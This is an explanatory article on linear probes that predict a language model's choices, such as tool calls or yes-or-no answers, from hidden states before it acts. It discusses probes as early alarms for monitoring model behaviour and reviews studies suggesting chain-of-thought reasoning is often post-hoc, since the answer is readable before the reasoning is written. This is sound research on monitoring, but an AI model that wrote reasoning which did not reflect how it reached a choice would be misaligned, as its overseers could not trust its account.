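# Linear probes that predict a language model's next choice, and whether their directions are stable

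## What a decision probe is and what it can be used to claim

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe is trained to predict a choice that a language model goes on to make, such as whether it calls a tool, it is a decision probe. A probe that predicts such a choice early could raise an alarm before the model acts. Researchers need a different kind of evidence for the much stronger claim that the probe's fitted weights show where inside the model the choice forms, even though the weights seem to show this.

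The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, they fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure temperature at many locations at once. Language researchers had already begun to do something similar, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to two 2015 studies of word vectors.

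### From a request to a hidden state

Suppose an assistant has access to a weather service. The model calls the service when a user asks "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" but answers directly when a user asks "Why does it rain more in winter?" The decision is the discrete choice of whether to call the service, which an observer records from the model's output. The term "decision" does not imply that the model weighed its options.

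A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one and appends it to the text. It calls a tool the same way, by writing a string of tokens in a special format.

Inside the model, each token of the request first becomes a vector (a list of numbers), its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks work by addition, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

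h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. The hidden state is the value of this total at one layer and one token position. For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. The last token of a prompt therefore has 29 of these vectors, counting the embedding. At that point the model has processed the whole request but written nothing, so this position is a natural place to look for a decision that hasn't yet appeared in the text.

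After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies the result, h, by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If u₁ is the row for the token that opens a tool call and u₂ is the row for a token that opens a direct answer, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (u₁ − u₂)·h, a weighted sum of the numbers in h. A linear readout of the choice therefore exists by construction at the end of the model, at the position where the choice is output as a token. Finding one there with a probe shows very little, and results from earlier layers and positions are more interesting.

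In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give a theoretical argument for expecting linear readings there too. Parts of the attention block also read the residual stream through linear maps, and any feature the model recovers through such a map must lie in a fixed subspace whatever the context. The argument covers only features that the model passes along in this way, and it doesn't show that a given probe picks up one of them.

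### The probe and its direction

Write h for the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and label each request 1 if the model then called the tool and 0 if it did not. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w holds one weight per coordinate of h, the dot product w·h multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid maps the total into the range from 0 to 1, so p can represent the probability of a tool call. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula without the constant for this tool-or-no-tool choice. Training picks the weights that minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the label that occurred). Many researchers also penalise the squared length of w to keep the weights small, as in *The Calls are Coming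 from Inside the Model* (2026), where the label is whether a tool call contains an error.

An example with two coordinates instead of 2,048 shows the arithmetic. Suppose training produced w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, and the Lisbon request has the hidden state (2, 1). Then w·h + b = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p = 0.82. The winter question has the hidden state (0.5, 1), so w·h + b = −0.75 and p = 0.32.

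The probability is one half wherever w·h + b = 0. These points form a boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The weight vector w is at right angles to the boundary and points to the "call" side. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) interpret the weights of a tool-use probe in this geometric way in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. Moving h along w raises the score, while moving it at right angles to w doesn't change it. For example, the states (2, 1) and (4, 4) are far apart, but w·h is 2 for both. Doubling both w and b would raise the Lisbon request's probability from 0.82 to 0.95 without moving the boundary. This is why people speak of a probe's direction, meaning the vector without its length.

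Another reason to think in directions rather than single coordinates is that the residual stream has no privileged basis, as Elhage and colleagues point out. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and get the same behaviour, so no single coordinate of a hidden state, such as the 317th, has special meaning. The rotation would preserve dot products and angles between vectors.

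Researchers often rescale each coordinate to a standard deviation of one before they fit the probe, so the weights apply to the rescaled coordinates. To return to the original coordinates, they divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a coordinate with standard deviation 3 becomes 0.2. This step matters whenever someone compares weights, and *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) includes it before comparing any directions. Below, "probe weights" always means weights in the original coordinates.

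The mean difference is a simpler way to get a direction and requires no training. It is the average hidden state of the requests that led to a call minus the average of those that did not. For example, suppose two requests with calls sit at (2, 1) and (4, 2), and two without sit at (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 2). The averages are (3, 1.5) and (1, 1.5), so the mean difference is (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate. The toy probe's w = (1.5, −1) separates the same four requests but points in a different direction, because the two coordinates rise together within each class and subtracting some of the second cancels part of that shared variation. Either vector could reasonably be called "the tool-call direction". Kazei encounters the same ambiguity with refusals and treats the two constructions as separate candidates.

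### Folds, AUROC and cosine similarity

With 2,048 weights and a few hundred requests, a linear classifier can almost always separate its own training examples, even if the labels are random. Its performance on the training data is therefore close to worthless as evidence, so researchers divide the data into folds. With 100 requests and five folds, they train on 80 requests, score the remaining 20, and rotate until every request has an out-of-fold score, which is a score from a probe that never trained on that request's fold. Esakkiraja and colleagues use five stratified folds, which all have the same balance of labels. If 60 of the 100 requests led to a call, each fold gets 12 of them. Examples derived from the same underlying question should all go into the same fold.

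AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the out-of-fold scores in one number. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three requests that led to a call, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two requests that didn't. The call scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one call and one non-call, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means every positive example scores above every negative one.

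AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the researcher does not have to choose a cut-off. It is also less misleading than accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a model calls the tool on 90 requests out of 100, a probe that always predicts a call is right 90 per cent of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. However, AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate, since halving every score leaves it unchanged.

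Cosine similarity compares two directions by dividing the dot product of their vectors by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For the toy probe and the toy mean difference, the dot product is 3 and the lengths are about 1.80 and 2, so the cosine is about 0.83, an angle of about 34 degrees. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.02 in size. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore much larger than expected by chance, even though the angle is still more than 70 degrees.

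### Three claims

Anyone who writes "We found the direction along which the model decides to call the tool" is making three claims: that the hidden state predicts the decision, that a particular direction is a reproducible property of the model and the task, and that the model uses that direction when it decides. The field's vocabulary makes these claims easy to confuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions, in a form that covers both measurement and control, in which projecting a hidden state onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction changes behaviour. If the hypothesis holds for a given concept, the same direction can be used for both, but this has to be shown for a newly fitted probe.

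The most modest of these claims is that the probe predicts the decision. To support it, the probe needs a good AUROC on requests it has not seen, and a higher one than a classifier can reach using surface features of the request, such as its length or keywords. This comparison is necessary because the model computes the hidden state from the prompt, so before generation starts, the hidden state cannot contain more information about the decision than the prompt does. Alain and Bengio make the general point that successive layers add no new information about the input, but make the existing information easier for a linear classifier to extract. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in another form. Prediction may be enough for an alarm system, and Barez and colleagues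 defend using probes for detection on these grounds, even where they support no causal conclusion.

Very different directions can have equally high AUROCs. In the toy example with four requests, the weights (1, 0.4) give the calls scores of 2.4 and 4.8 and the non-calls scores of 0.9 and 2.3, so the AUROC is 1. The weights (1, −1.2) give the calls 0.8 and 1.6 and the non-calls −0.7 and −0.9, so the AUROC is also 1, although the two weight vectors are 72 degrees apart. Anyone who claims that one of these directions is a property of the model has to show that fresh data would produce it again. The basic test is to estimate the direction twice, on halves of the data that share no items, and take the cosine between the two estimates.

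A claim that a direction reproduces on fresh data is incomplete without a description of how the new data differ from the old. A direction estimated from 200 weather requests might recur on another 200 under the same instructions to the model but shift when the instructions change. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) separates these cases by varying the items and the surrounding prompt text independently.

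Whether the model uses the direction w is a causal question that a probe's predictive accuracy cannot settle. Belinkov attributes this difficulty to the probe being trained separately from the model, without regard to what the model does with its hidden state afterwards. Later layers read the residual stream through their own matrices. If none of those matrices responds to movement along w, the probe can read the decision off w perfectly while that component of the hidden state has no effect on the output. In the weather example, the hidden state might encode that the request names a city. Because such requests tend to lead to calls, a probe would use this information to predict calls on every fresh sample, whether or not the information helps produce them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probing should only generate hypotheses, which other methods, especially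 causal interventions, must then confirm.

The direct test is to change the hidden state along the direction while the model runs (called steering) and see whether the choice changes. The test also needs comparison interventions, because a large enough push in any direction may disturb the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the effects of altering components that the probe weights heavily, components that the model's output is sensitive to, and random components. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls a behaviour may be just one of several internal structures that do, so a positive result would not show that the direction is unique.

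## Defining the decision, its label and the moment of reading

A probe learns to predict whatever label it is trained on, so a high AUROC shows only that the probe predicts that label well. For the request "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?", a researcher could record whether the model called the weather service (a behaviour label), whether it should have called it (a normative label), or whether its final answer was right (a correctness label). Only the behaviour label records a decision. The three labels can differ for the same request, since a model might call the service unnecessarily, misread the forecast and give a wrong answer.

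Benchmark labels often give the action a model should take, not the one it takes, which makes it easy to train a probe on the wrong target. When2Call, a test of when models should use tools, gives a correct action for every request: call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the available tools can't help. Esakkiraja and colleagues use its requests but take their labels from what each model did. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels could score well even on a model that never calls a tool.

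### Needing a tool and calling one

Cheng and colleagues measured whether a model needed a tool and whether it called one on the same questions, which were 4,000 generated arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The need label depends on the model, because a smaller model may fail to solve a problem that a larger one solves alone. They ran each question ten times without tools, with some randomness in the output, and marked a tool as necessary if any answer was wrong. Then they offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

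Across two Qwen3 models and two Llama models, need and behaviour disagreed on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions. The arithmetic counts for two of the models show how different the disagreements can be:

| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 |
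| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 |

To score their probes, Cheng and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement between predictions and labels, 0 for chance and −1 for complete disagreement:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. When the two classes are equally common and so are the two kinds of error, an MCC of 0.4 corresponds to 70 per cent accuracy.

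The same formula can measure how closely the two labels agree. Treating each call in the table as a prediction that the tool was needed gives an MCC of 0.22 for Qwen3-8B and −0.07 for the Llama model. The Llama model called the calculator on 25 per cent of the problems where it needed it and 31 per cent of those where it didn't, so a probe that predicted its calls perfectly would do slightly worse than chance at predicting when it needed the calculator.

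Cheng and colleagues fitted separate probes for need and for calling at every layer and each of the last 20 tokens of the query, and scored them on a held-out 30 per cent of the data. On arithmetic, the need probe exceeded an MCC of 0.4 over broad regions of the middle and late layers in most models. On TruthfulQA those regions were much smaller, and decent scores appeared mainly in the Llama models, near the end of the query. The call probe reached 0.4 over broad regions of nearly every model on both datasets, and scored highest in late layers and near the last token. The researchers also probed a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, at all 80 layers and the last five tokens. There the need probe reached 0.4 at 86 per cent of the layer and token combinations on arithmetic but only 40 per cent on TruthfulQA. The call probe did so at 99 per cent on arithmetic and 90 per cent on TruthfulQA.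 The researchers suggest that need is easier to read on arithmetic because the difficulty of a sum is visible in its surface form, while the difficulty of a factual question is hard to tell from its wording.

At the last token and last layer of the 70B model, the cosine between the need weights and the call weights was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing and doing. However, values near zero may be partly expected. No single direction could predict both labels well where they barely correlate, as in the Llama model above, and noise in either set of weights also moves the cosine closer to zero.

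A need probe predicts whether a model needs a tool, which is different from whether it will call one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled a task as needing tools if the model failed it without them. They predicted this label from the last input token with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, and the probe's accuracy on need doesn't show that anyone could predict those calls.

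The need label also depends on how many runs the researcher requires the model to get right. If a model gets a sum wrong in 5 per cent of runs, the chance of at least one error is 23 per cent in five runs, 40 per cent in ten and 54 per cent in fifteen. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 26.2 per cent with five runs to 34.7 per cent with fifteen. Asking the model whether it needs a tool is a poor substitute, because in the same study, adding this question before the task changed the model's calling behaviour on 18 to 49 per cent of the arithmetic problems, depending on the model.

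### Predicting whether the answer will be right

A correctness label describes an outcome, which depends on the facts as well as on the model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden state at the last token of a question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. Their probe's direction was the difference between the mean hidden states for right and wrong answers. To score a new hidden state, they subtracted the midpoint of the two means and projected the result onto this direction.

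In six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the direction in the models' hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, the trivia questions used to train it. In five of the six models, a classifier that saw only an embedding of the question text from another company's model did better. The direction did better on new subjects. On questions about which country a city is in, it scored 0.73 to 0.88, against 0.66 to 0.71 for the text classifier. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the direction scored only 0.50 to 0.60. The team also trained separate directions on their smaller datasets and found most of them close to perpendicular, which they take as a sign that some had picked up cues specific to one dataset.

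The transfer between factual subjects is good evidence that the hidden state carries information about the model's own competence. It isn't evidence about a choice, because a model that gives a wrong birth year has not chosen to be wrong. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* also concerns competence rather than choice. It reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone.

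 The label in this 2026 paper is a pass or a fail, which again describes an outcome.

A correctness label can still partly reflect the model's choice of whether to answer. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and the team counted these replies as incorrect. The replies clustered at the low end of the probe's direction, below the failed attempts, so the probe partly separates declining from trying. Kazei keeps refusals separate from wrong answers, sorting 784 responses into 235 correct answers, 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers. A probe that compares refusals with wrong answers has a behaviour label, because neither group contains a correct answer and the groups differ in whether the model tried to answer.

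### Where to read the hidden state

Each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "rain" in "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" therefore contains nothing about Lisbon. The last prompt token is the earliest position that covers the whole request, and it also covers everything else in the prompt. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a test that kept the request the same but removed the requested tool from the list. The hidden state after the deletion predicted the model's replacement tool better than the state before it. In the last layer, exactly one of the two states gave the right answer in 21 cases, and in 18 of those it was the state after the deletion. A description of the reading position is therefore incomplete without the tool list and the instructions.

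Models that write a chain of thought give a probe more positions to read. Esakkiraja and colleagues use nine, from just before the first reasoning token, through points between 5 and 75 per cent of the way along the reasoning, to its last token and the first token after it, which they call the decision token. The hidden state at a position has already processed that position's token and produces the next one, so a probe at the decision token may only be reading a choice that is already in the text. The latest position before the decision token is the last token of the reasoning.

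A live alarm can't use percentage positions, because the location of the 5 per cent point, for example, is unknown until the reasoning has ended. That point is token 10 in a chain of 200 tokens and token 200 in a chain of 4,000, so if the length of the reasoning is related to the choice, the position itself carries information about the label. Fixed token counts avoid both problems, but they compare chains at different stages of the argument.

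### When the output layer already gives the choice

With reasoning switched on, the model predicts the first word of its reasoning at the last prompt token, and the tool call may come thousands of tokens later. With reasoning switched off, the model can predict the marker that opens the call at that token. In that case, a single linear map turns the token's final hidden state into the scores, or logits, that determine the choice.

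Cheng and colleagues' measure of the probability of a call makes this concrete. They divide the probability of the tool-call marker by the sum of that probability and the probability of the most likely other token. This equals the sigmoid of the log-probability ratio given earlier:

P(call) = sigmoid((u_tool − u_other)·h)

P(call), the probability of the tool-call marker relative to the best alternative token, has the form of a logistic regression probe on the normalised final hidden state h. Its weights are u_tool − u_other, the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows, and it has no constant. Under greedy decoding, the model calls the tool exactly when P(call) exceeds one half. If the best alternative is always the same token, these weights predict every call without any training. If it varies, say between "The" and "Because", the marker's logit must exceed those of several tokens,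 and a single linear probe can only approximate that condition.

The raw hidden state separates the two outcomes as well as the normalised state that enters the output matrix. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) writes out this normalisation for a general model. In the Qwen and Llama families, the normalisation divides the hidden state by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain. Dividing by a positive number can't change which of two logits is larger, and the weights can absorb the gains. The normalisation does matter when comparing directions between layers. For example, Kazei's stored "layer 28" is the normalised state, while the steering experiments in the same paper act on the state before normalisation.

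When the choice is one token away, high accuracy in the last layers is therefore little evidence that a probe can predict ahead. This applies to Cheng and colleagues' call probe at the last query token, and probably to Kazei's refusal probe, whose accuracy rises with depth and peaks at the deepest layer. If refusals tend to start with the same few words, a probe at that layer can succeed by reading those words' logits. At positions further from the choice, the difference between the two logits is a good baseline because it needs no training and a useful probe should beat it.

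The problem affects only behaviour labels. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reads the hidden state at the position that produces the model's "Yes" or "No", but it studies information about cause and effect that these answers don't express. The output logits therefore don't supply its labels by construction.

### Sampling and repeated runs

Most deployed models sample each token by dividing the logits by a temperature, applying a softmax and drawing at random from the resulting probabilities. If the tool-call marker's logit is 1 higher than that of the only other likely token, greedy decoding always calls the tool, while sampling calls it about 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 81 per cent at temperature 0.7. The hidden state before the draw determines this probability but not which token is drawn.

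This limits the AUROC a probe can reach. Suppose half the requests have a call probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, and the researcher records one sampled run of each. Some low-probability requests will lead to calls and some high-probability ones will not, so even a probe that outputs the exact probability for every request would have an AUROC of only 0.80. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues make the same point about correctness labels, and set the temperature to zero to avoid the problem.

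Alternatively, a researcher can run each request many times and predict the proportion of runs that produce a call. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes properties of the current run from the distribution over reruns. The distinction matters most before a chain of thought, when the model has yet to sample thousands of tokens. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the proportion, with a standard error of 0.16 when the true probability is one half. All ten belong in the same cross-validation fold because they come from one request.

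Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this order may depend on how many requests a server processes together, which gives the same prompt slightly different logits on different occasions. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then diverges. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a Qwen3-8B prompt produced a different token at position 58 when the server processed eight copies together, but not when it processed 32 or 128, though one prompt can't show how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch size and found that 32-bit arithmetic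 almost eliminated the variation.

Small differences can grow over a long task. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted type of action at points within tool-using tasks, let the model finish each task at temperature zero, and labelled each point with the action that led to the best result. Over three repetitions, the best action changed at 345 of 725 points. This label depends on the results of whole episodes, so it changes more often than a single call-or-answer choice would. The finding is still a good reason to generate the labels twice and report how many change.

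Hidden states often come from a separate run from the one that generated the text. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* generated tool calls with vLLM, a fast serving program that exposed only the last layer's hidden states, then passed the finished text through a slower program to collect the other layers' states. The text is identical in both runs, but the computed values may differ slightly. Checking that the second program also ranks the recorded token first would catch cases where the difference changes the model's top choice.

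### Outputs that fit neither class

Some outputs are neither a valid call nor a direct answer. When Sun and colleagues told two Llama models to reason before acting, the models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call. A strict parser would label these outputs "no call". Dropping them would also bias the data, because *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) shows that probes on the input tokens can predict failures to follow the output format. The dropped examples therefore differ systematically from the rest in their hidden states, and the remaining data may look cleaner than the model's real behaviour.

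Length limits cause a similar problem. In a second test environment, Liu and colleagues cut episodes off after a fixed number of turns, and the scoring program scored every unfinished episode zero. An episode ended on its own only when the task was handed to a human. The controller they trained on these labels chose the handoff at all 6,771 decision points, and they attributed this to their labelling, not the controller. A chain of thought that hits its token limit before reaching a decision can be wrongly labelled "no call" in the same way.

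Class imbalance limits how much the data can show, whatever the metric. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct called the search tool on 162 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions, so a 30 per cent test set contains only about 49 calls. Adding easy requests would enlarge the dataset but add few calls. Collecting requests for which the model's behaviour varies is better. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues similarly chose datasets on which their models were neither almost always right nor almost always wrong.

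### A specification for the weather assistant

For the weather assistant, a researcher could settle these choices before fitting a probe as follows:

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Item | One user request, with the same instructions and tool list every time |
| Label | 1 if the reply contains a valid call to the weather service, 0 if the model finishes its reply without attempting one |
| Other outputs | Count malformed calls and cut-off replies separately; repeat the analysis with malformed calls labelled 1 |
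| Decoding | Greedy, reasoning off, fixed software, precision and batch size; generate all labels twice and report how many change |
| Sampled check | Ten runs at the deployment temperature on a subset of requests, to estimate call probabilities |
| Hidden state | Last prompt token, after every layer, before the final normalisation |
| Main result | A middle layer, chosen without the test data; report the last layers separately as a readout of the logits |
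| Class balance | Report the number of calls and non-calls in every fold |

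## How early published probes predict a choice

A probe trained on behaviour labels at the last prompt token can test how much of a choice is readable before the model writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that a linear probe could read most of the choice of whether to call a tool. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open models that reason in text before they act, on When2Call and on a second benchmark they built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The BFCL set combines simple requests that an available tool can handle with requests that no available tool fits.

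They fitted a separate logistic regression at each of their nine positions and at roughly every fourth layer. Before the first reasoning token, the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The strongest probes were in the middle and late layers. The AUROC fell to a low about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, then rose close to 1 by the end. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same pattern.

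### The early dip and the agreement between probes

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip appears because reasoning introduces uncertainty, perhaps as a way of checking the initial choice. The dip could also be an artifact of comparing hidden states at different tokens. The chat format normally ends every prompt with the same tokens, so before the reasoning starts, the probe reads every example at the same token. Five per cent of the way into the reasoning, one example may be at the word "weather" and another at a comma, which adds variation unrelated to the choice.

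*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this explanation plausible. It used probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, would choose on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions from 57 subjects. A linear probe that read a single token, anywhere in the response, was right 32 per cent of the time, against about 28 per cent by chance. An attention probe was right 88 per cent of the time. It learns a vector q, scores every hidden state so far by its dot product with q, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and applies a linear classifier to the weighted average. It can therefore give most of the weight to the few tokens that encode the answer.

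This problem affects the probes in the tool-calling study less, because each was trained for a single position, but the 5 per cent point still falls on different words in different examples. The model can also attend back to the last prompt token throughout its reasoning, so a dip at one later token doesn't mean the model has lost the information.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also found that probes applied before and at the end of the reasoning agreed on more than 80 per cent of examples. This adds little evidence that the choice stays the same beyond what the AUROC already provides. The late probe matched the model's actual choice almost perfectly, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as predicting the choice correctly. If the scores of calls and non-calls follow two equally wide bell curves and the classes are the same size, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of 82 per cent, and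 0.95 to 88 per cent. Where the probes disagreed, either the early probe misread the model or the model's choice changed, and the agreement rate doesn't show which. For GPT-OSS-20B the early agreement was lower, although its early AUROC was also high.

### Yes-or-no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the same effect in yes-or-no answers. Their four tasks ask whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from premises about the order of some objects. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models can write out their reasoning when asked, but unlike reasoning models, they were not trained to reason at length. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, listed by the ICML conference,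 has the same three authors and a nearly identical abstract, so it is the same study and not independent confirmation.

Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the hidden state at the final colon, then let the model reason and answer. Over 500 training examples, they took the difference between the mean hidden states of the "yes" and "no" cases as the probe's direction. They scored 500 test examples by the cosine between the hidden state and this direction. They randomised which answer was option A and labelled the examples by meaning, so a probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

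The first number in each cell below is the AUROC at the best layer. The second is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model reasons before answering instead of answering at once.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social acceptability | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 / +4.1 | 0.996 / +2.6 | 0.924 / +9.2 | 0.688 / −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 / +0.4 | 0.996 / −1.2 | 0.956 / +11.2 | 0.878 / +24.2 |
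| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 / −10.4 | 0.993 / −0.4 | 0.808 / +7.8 | 0.707 / +3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 / 0.0 | 0.998 / −1.4 | 0.903 / +11.2 | 0.690 / +10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 / +11.8 | 0.998 / −0.6 | 0.961 / +7.4 | 0.778 / +10.2 |

The anachronism probe must have picked up something much closer to the model's own judgement, including its mistakes, than to the correct answer. After reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on only 67 per cent of these questions. If its errors were spread evenly over the two answers, a probe that read the correct answer perfectly from the question would have predicted the model's own answer with an AUROC of about 0.67, whereas this probe reached 0.988.

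Cox and colleagues explain the low AUROCs on logical deduction by noting that models gain most from reasoning on that task, so they probably work out the answer while they write. This explanation fits the results only partly. The average gain was nearly the same on logical deduction (9.7 points) and sports (9.4 points), but the average AUROC was 0.75 on logical deduction and 0.91 on sports. Within logical deduction, the models at the extremes even show the opposite pattern. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

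The accuracy gain is also an imperfect measure of the reasoning's effect, because the prompts for immediate answers left reasoning out of their worked examples too. Qwen 2.5 7B gained 11.8 points on anachronisms, although the probe predicted its answers almost perfectly before the model wrote anything. The worked reasoning in the prompt may have helped this model more than generating its own did.

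Cox and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-OSS-20B and found much lower AUROCs on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC stayed above 0.9. They suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text. But the other study predicted the same model's tool calls early, so the kind of choice matters as well as the kind of model. The two studies also used different probes, a mean difference in one and a logistic regression in the other.

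### A probe that can abstain

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* describes probes that abstain when their confidence is low. The main experiments train a linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last prompt token, in layer 18 of 32, to predict the answer the model will give after writing an explanation. Accuracy varied widely across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, reaching 88 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

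The paper sets the threshold for abstaining with a method from conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to calibrate a classifier's confidence. The probe predicts the labels of a validation set that it did not train on. The threshold is the lowest confidence level above which at least 90 per cent of these predictions are correct. On a new request, the probe makes a prediction only if its confidence reaches that threshold, and otherwise the model continues as usual.

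Suppose the weather assistant has 200 validation requests. The probe is at least 70 per cent confident on 120 of them and right on 100 of those (83 per cent). It is at least 80 per cent confident on 80 and right on 73 of those (91 per cent). If these are the only two candidate thresholds, the rule selects 80 per cent, and the probe makes a prediction for 40 per cent of requests. If no threshold reaches 90 per cent accuracy, the probe abstains on every request.

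The paper calls this a provable guarantee on the error, which seems too strong. The standard conformal theorem guarantees that a set of candidate labels contains the true label at a chosen rate across all examples, as long as the validation examples and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. It doesn't guarantee the error rate among the examples on which a probe is confident. Choosing the threshold on the validation set also makes that error rate look a little better than it is. In one of the paper's tasks, the accuracy of the confident predictions fell to 84 per cent.

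The rule is still useful. On the multiple-choice sets, the probe made a prediction for 37 per cent of questions on average. Across 27 text classification datasets, accepting the probe's confident predictions and letting the model reason only when the probe was not confident reduced computation by 65 per cent on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points. The loss is small partly because the probe tends to make mistakes on questions that the model would also get wrong after reasoning.

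The same method can predict other behaviours, but the share of cases on which the probe is confident varies greatly:

- Whether the model would refuse a harmful request was the easiest to predict, with confident predictions on 83 per cent of examples.
- For declining to answer an unanswerable question, the figure was 44 per cent on one dataset and 15 per cent on another. Confident predictions about refusing and declining were right more than 90 per cent of the time.
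- For failures to produce a required JSON format, the probe was confident on a little over 8 per cent of examples in two datasets and abstained completely on a third. This was the task where accuracy fell to 84 per cent.
- For answers in which the model would have low confidence, the probe typically made predictions on about 4 per cent of examples.

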